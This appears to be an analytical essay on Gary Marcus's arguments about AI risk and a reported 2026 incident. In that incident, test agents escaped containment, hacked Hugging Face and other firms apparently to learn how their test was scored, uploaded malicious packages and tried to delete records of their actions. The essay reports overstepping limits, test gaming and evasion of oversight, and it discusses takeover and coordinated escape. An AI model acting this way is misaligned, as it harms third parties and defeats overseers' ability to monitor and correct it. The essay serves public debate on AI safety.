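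A species spread across the planet is well protected against a single catastrophe, since a pandemic, for example, may never reach a remote island. Being spread out helps much less against an opponent that keeps power for decades. In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, the AI covers the Earth with data centres and laboratories, so people who survived a first attack would gradually run out of places to live. Marcus's argument is therefore a strong reason to doubt sudden extinction by a weapon, but a weak reason to doubt extinction after a lasting takeover.

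In September 2026, Coxon's resignation post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios, and Hubinger publicly backed him. Marcus defended Coxon against false claims about his career, but saw little reason to think that people at OpenAI and Anthropic understand the world outside their technical field. He wrote that those who predict doom are in effect imagining a war between humans and machines, yet seem to know "not the slightest thing about how war works".

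In his review, Marcus quoted the Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke's remark that no plan survives contact with the enemy. He argued that an AI's first attack might fail, and that people could then fight back. Mowshowitz doubted that humanity would unite and suddenly act ruthlessly. He also argued that the point hardly matters for policy, because a large chance of a superintelligence winning would be reason enough not to build one.

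Marcus's review comes fairly close to that conclusion. He agreed that nobody knows how to align AI, that superintelligence might come relatively soon and could be dangerous, and that the short-term benefits of AI may not be worth the long-term risks. He rejected the claims that a superintelligence would inevitably try to eliminate everyone and that people could do nothing to stop it.

Marcus's doubts about total extinction also leave room for outcomes nearly as bad. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that September, expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment. In that case, he wrote, "most people could die". Humanity would not be extinct if AI held power permanently and most people were dead, so the resilience of the species is no argument against that outcome. To argue that takeover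 itself is unlikely, Marcus has to rely on his doubts about autonomy, motive and the pace of progress.

The two sides hardly disagree about today's systems. Hubinger considers the risk from current models low, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns after warning*, but he fears superintelligence that arises when AI systems repeatedly improve AI. The failures of present agents are evidence against that fear only if their causes will persist in later systems. That became harder to believe once time horizons began to double every few months.

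### Do the warnings help the companies?

Marcus also thinks warnings of doom do harm. In his critique of *AI 2027*, he called such stories "practically marketing materials" for OpenAI and Anthropic, because they make superintelligence seem imminent and achievable only by today's companies. He added that stories about a race between the US and China strengthen the hawks in both countries. By September 2026, he had concluded that a decade of such warnings had mainly made the leading companies richer and more powerful, and that investors "toss in billions more" with each one.

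Many people also suspected Hubinger's post of being "fear marketing", since it appeared weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public. Axios answers that prominent researchers have said similar things for years. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the warnings are insincere, but Marcus believes at least some of the companies mean what they say. He objects to the effect of the warnings, and that objection has no bearing on whether they are true.

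The effect of the warnings is also less one-sided than he suggests. Investors had other reasons to put money into AI, such as its growing usefulness for programming, and it is hard to tell how much the warnings added. The warnings have also encouraged politicians to act against the companies' plans. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence and, that September, invited other senators to a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers".

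## How unreliable agents can still be dangerous

Marcus's doubts about an AI takeover never made him complacent. In March 2023, when most people knew LLMs only as chatbots, he named the danger that worried him "MAI risk", for mediocre AI, meaning unreliable systems that many people use and that have access to the outside world. In his view, the critical variable "is not intelligence but power", which in practice often means access. For example, a single idiot with the nuclear codes could in principle destroy the world.

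Most of Marcus's examples involved criminals and terrorists, who could use LLMs for fraud, propaganda or worse. But he also saw that companies were starting to connect LLMs to other software even though the models hallucinate. A start-up called Adept had just raised $350 million to let LLMs operate almost any program. "The real issue is control," he wrote, and people had little control even over the systems of the day.

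Unreliable agents can be dangerous even if their unreliability makes a takeover unlikely, because a single mistake can cause an accident, whereas a takeover plan needs most of its steps to work. If each action by an agent has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing serious harm, a hundred actions will almost certainly be harmless. But if customers' agents take a million actions in total, the chance of at least one serious accident is about 63%. Accidents can also become more frequent as agents improve. If developers halve the error rate while use grows tenfold, accidents become five times as frequent.

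### Grok and the 3% estimate

Marcus applied the idea to Musk's company xAI in July 2025. It had just released a new version of its chatbot, Grok, which produced antisemitic and sexually violent text for days while xAI failed to stop it. The company blamed one incident on a few small changes, and Marcus inferred that xAI was aligning its models by trial and error.

Marcus's post lists eleven ingredients of a disaster. Only two describe the AI, which is powerful and poorly controlled. The rest describe a person with worldwide reach, devoted followers, leverage over governments and a taste for risk. He thought Musk fitted. Musk had said that even if AI turned out badly for humanity, he would at least like to be alive to see it. He also hoped to build billions of robots, and the US Defense Department had begun using Grok.

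Poor control thus raised Marcus's p(doom) to about 3%, two months after he had cited the unreliability of agents as a reason to think the *AI 2027* scenario almost impossible. An AI has to plan well to seize power by itself, but not if a powerful person has already spread it across the world. Marcus still kept his estimate low, partly because he thought Grok was hardly smart enough to plan world domination.

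### The incidents of 2026

In mid-July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an intruder, probably an AI agent, had broken into its systems. The following week, OpenAI said that two of its most capable models were responsible, according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. The company had been testing the models' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be closed. The models reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, apparently to find out how the test was scored.

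In late August it emerged that hundreds of agents had taken part. They had exchanged tens of thousands of messages, and some had tried to delete records of their actions. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) reports that Anthropic's agents had hacked four other companies and Meta's agents had hacked one. OpenAI's agents had also attacked a German wiki and RubyGems, a widely used code repository. Researchers said the agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages to RubyGems, while OpenAI called their actions "benign". By late September, the Axios count that Marcus relayed had reached tens of thousands of incidents.

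### Do agents want anything?

Speaking on American public television on 31 August, Marcus gave two explanations for the attack. Brangham and Norris record in *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation* that he said the systems were getting "stronger and more powerful", and that OpenAI had failed to contain and monitor them. He still thought the systems were "fundamentally not actually that smart", and that nobody could simply tell them not to steal and expect them to understand.

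He also read out a message in which one of the agents had described the attack as "arguably unauthorized". To Marcus this showed how weak the monitoring was, since the message should have set off an alarm. The message also complicates his explanation, because the agent's output labelled the action correctly and the agent still carried on. Marcus could reply that the words were imitation and had no influence on what the agent did next. In that case, an agent better at judging what its operators permit would not necessarily be safer, because the judgement also has to govern its actions.

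On the same day, Marcus objected to a viral essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had described the agents as a series of secret "civilizations" that rose and fell inside OpenAI. In *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, Marcus (2026) reprinted a reply by the neuroscientist Anil Seth. Patel had written that agents became giddy with excitement, desperately wanted things and died trying to get them. Seth answered that agents feel nothing, want nothing and cannot die, and that they follow their code "just as water finds its way down a slope".

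Seth objected to anthropomorphic language for practical reasons. He thought it distracts people from OpenAI's poor containment, misleads them about why the agents acted as they did, and encourages calls for AI rights. Marcus agreed that society would not get through this period well if it anthropomorphized AI too much, but he admitted on television that everyday vocabulary makes anthropomorphism hard to avoid.

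Seth is right that nothing in the incident requires excitement or self-sacrifice. But "wanting" can be shorthand for persistence, and that use of the word helps with prediction. An engineer who assumes an agent is "trying" to get the answers to a test will expect it to look for another route when one is blocked, which an engineer who thinks of water on a slope may overlook. No one wrote code telling the agents to attack Hugging Face. Training shaped their behaviour, and the results surprised the people who trained them.

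### From negligence to a recall

In September, Marcus (2026) called in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* for a public boycott and for a pause in building, or at least deploying, AI that people cannot align. He summarized his view as "my p(doom) is low; my p(dystopia) is high." Extinction didn't worry him much, but he feared pathogens designed with AI, wars that begin with AI-generated disinformation, and attacks on critical infrastructure. He insisted that machines were too unreliable to trust, not too smart, and that people were giving them too much power.

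As a remedy, Marcus proposed returning to deterministic AI, which always gives the same output for the same input. He pointed out that no search engine or route planner has ever broken out of a test environment and hacked a website by itself. However, a deterministic system can still make mistakes, and it will repeat them whenever it gets the same input. An LLM that always picks the most probable next word is close to deterministic, and it could still choose a forbidden action every time. Marcus's 2023 essay suggests a better explanation, that search engines are safe because they have very little power to act.

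A week later, in *Sam Altman says trust me*, Marcus (2026) compared relying on AI companies to police themselves with letting cigarette companies make their own safety decisions. He also wrote that he was "not at all sure" that AI would ever attack humans on its own, or get very far if it did.

At the end of the month The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had warned executives about poor monitoring months before the attack. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, Marcus (2026) demanded new management and expected the story to feature in lawsuits. The story reminded him of the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car notorious because its fuel tank could catch fire in a crash and Ford had known about the danger. The "so-called rogue agents", he added, "actually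 do what they are programmed to do".

Marcus asked for a temporary recall of general-purpose agents on 26 September and repeated the demand more forcefully on 10 October, after news of a fairly serious incident at Anthropic. He wrote that open-ended agents with internet access should come off the market until somebody can fix them, "just like a car with defective brakes". He compared the Trump administration's request for more disclosure to asking criminals for monthly reports on their crimes. By 24 November, in *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking*, Marcus (2026) was asking the companies to withdraw such agents voluntarily and the federal government to step in if they refused.

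People can support the proposal without agreeing on how intelligent agents are. If a mediocre system is dangerous because of its access, taking away that access reduces the danger whether Marcus or his critics are right about LLMs. Programming agents could still work on the files their users give them.

But a recall would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which took place during a company's internal testing. To stop such attacks, governments would have to regulate what companies do before they release a model. The comparison with brakes is also too optimistic, since a carmaker knows how to replace faulty brakes. Marcus wrote in September that the industry has no real way to make LLMs reliable, so his temporary recall could last for years. A recall in the United States would not cover Chinese agents either. Marcus answered the same objection to a boycott by saying that the US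 should make a deal with China.

### Failure or unauthorised success?

Marcus calls agents unreliable both when they get a company's accounts wrong and when they break into another company to find the answers to a test. The accounting error suggests that agents are too weak for the work, but the break-in succeeded without anyone's permission, which suggests that they are strong enough to do damage.

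In the attack on Hugging Face, the agents mainly succeeded at things they were not authorised to do. They left their environment, entered another company's systems and took files. They did too much for OpenAI to get the test it wanted. The incidents in which Anthropic's and Meta's agents hacked other companies appear to be similar. The RubyGems case is less clear, since the agents reportedly uploaded packages but only tried to steal passwords and the like. Grok's outbursts of 2025 were plain failures by a chatbot. The Axios total of tens of thousands of incidents does not show how many were of each kind, and many may have been trivial.

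Some task failures resemble break-ins more than they seem to. The AgentCompany agent that renamed another user changed the situation so that its task looked possible, which is roughly what an agent does when it looks for the answers to its own test. The result was comic in 2024 because the agent was weak and the company was a simulation. As agents become more capable, more of these shortcuts will work unless training discourages them. Rabanser and colleagues found that the newest models broke fewer rules in simulated customer service, which is some sign that training does discourage them.

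### Escape or carelessness?

Marcus's critics saw the incidents as a warning of something much worse. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the attack for METR, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" (quoted by Futrelle). She feared that future agents might hide their actions better, so that people would get no clearer warning before it was too late. The economist Joshua Gans had argued for years that governments should wait for evidence of harm before slowing AI down. In *It's worse*, Gans (2026) concluded that the evidence had arrived, much sooner than he had imagined.

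Others think the talk of escape lets OpenAI off too lightly. In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) write that there is "no evidence to suggest that these agents could not be controlled". They warn investigators that the company could use a story about a rogue model as its legal defence. A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are looking into the case. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, accuses journalists of repeating the industry's boasts about its products. Jerry Kaplan, who has worked on AI since the 1970s, calls the idea of an uprising "complete and absolute nonsense" in Lehmann's *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (2026). Like Marcus, he still worries about agents, and would rather discuss cybersecurity and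 product liability.

By a strict definition, people did not lose control, because OpenAI was able to stop the agents once it decided to. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* cites a similar distinction by the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, who reserves "rogue AI" for a system that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control, and considers the July attack mere misbehaviour. The post then asks how far a smarter system might have gone, for instance whether it would have tried to cover its tracks. A month later, it emerged that some of the agents had tried to cover theirs.

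However, the ability to control agents helps little if nobody uses it. Nguyen and colleagues count about nine weeks between the first warning signs, in late May, and the end of the experiments. Staff noticed forbidden internet access in May but let the tests continue, and did the same after another alert in June. In early July they found a serious breach inside OpenAI, took partial measures and resumed the tests. The attack on Hugging Face came within days. As late as 29 July, OpenAI found a copy of a model still running.

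This record supports the charge of negligence, but it also weakens the argument that people will stop a clumsy AI after its first visible failures. At OpenAI, people saw three sets of warnings and kept going. Outsiders under attack would probably react faster than researchers with a deadline, but researchers will usually see the trouble first.

Several commentators find it reassuring that the software did what its makers built it to do. In The Week's *Rogue AI* (2026), the technology writer David Berlind says the agents had a directive to reach their goal "no matter what", and that the industry hadn't expected them to do it so well. His account rules out a rebellion, but it fits the kind of harm without malice that Yudkowsky and Soares predict.

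What happened required both managers careless enough to give the agents an opportunity and agents capable of taking it. The agents of 2024, some of which could not close a welcome message, would have done little with the same opportunity. A court may need to consider only the managers' negligence, but a forecaster has to consider the agents' capability too, and ask whether every company with powerful agents will be careful enough when moving fast makes it money. Outsiders cannot yet say how much care would have been enough because, as Higgins notes, METR's investigation did not assess how effective OpenAI's safeguards were.

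### Is Marcus consistent?

Marcus's writing about agents is easy to criticize. In 2025 he wrote about agents that failed at most office tasks, and he expected agents that could do serious AI research to remain demos for years. In 2026 he called for the recall of agents he considered so dangerous that "every minute we wait risks disaster". Someone who had relied on his 2025 account would not have expected hundreds of agents to coordinate an attack on another company.

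He also uses "unreliable" in two senses. In 2025 he mostly meant that agents fail to finish what people ask of them, but by September 2026 he meant that people cannot trust them to stay within limits. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were unreliable mainly in the second sense. If failing at a task and succeeding at a break-in both count as unreliability, it is hard to see what an agent could do, short of behaving perfectly, that would count against his view that agents are unreliable.

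In his defence, Marcus made both claims before the incidents. In August 2025, the month in which he called agents mostly a dud, he and the security researcher Nathan Hamiel published an essay titled "LLMs + Coding Agents = Security Nightmare". He issued further warnings in February and May 2026, and says he raised the security risks of agents with the Senate as early as May 2023. Anyone who had read those warnings would have been less surprised by the attack. His forecasts of failure were also about whether people could depend on agents, and OpenAI could not depend on these. He had also made an exception for narrow uses. In hacking, as in programming, an agent can usually tell at once whether an attempt has worked, so agents tend to improve at it quickly.

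The defence is stronger, at least against the charge that Marcus contradicted himself, because an agent can be too erratic to keep a company's books and still be capable enough to break into its computers. The incidents do more to weaken the argument that a takeover is improbable because agents are unreliable. That argument assumes that agents their operators can't rely on will also be bad at long, coordinated activity against their operators' wishes, but in July agents were good enough at it to attack another company.

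If each of 1,200 agents has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting past some barrier, and their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70%. That agent can then tell the others how. The real chance would be lower, because copies of the same model tend to get stuck in the same places, but a group can still be far more reliable than any of its members. Marcus made much the same point on television when he said that the risk grows with the number of agents doing the hacking.
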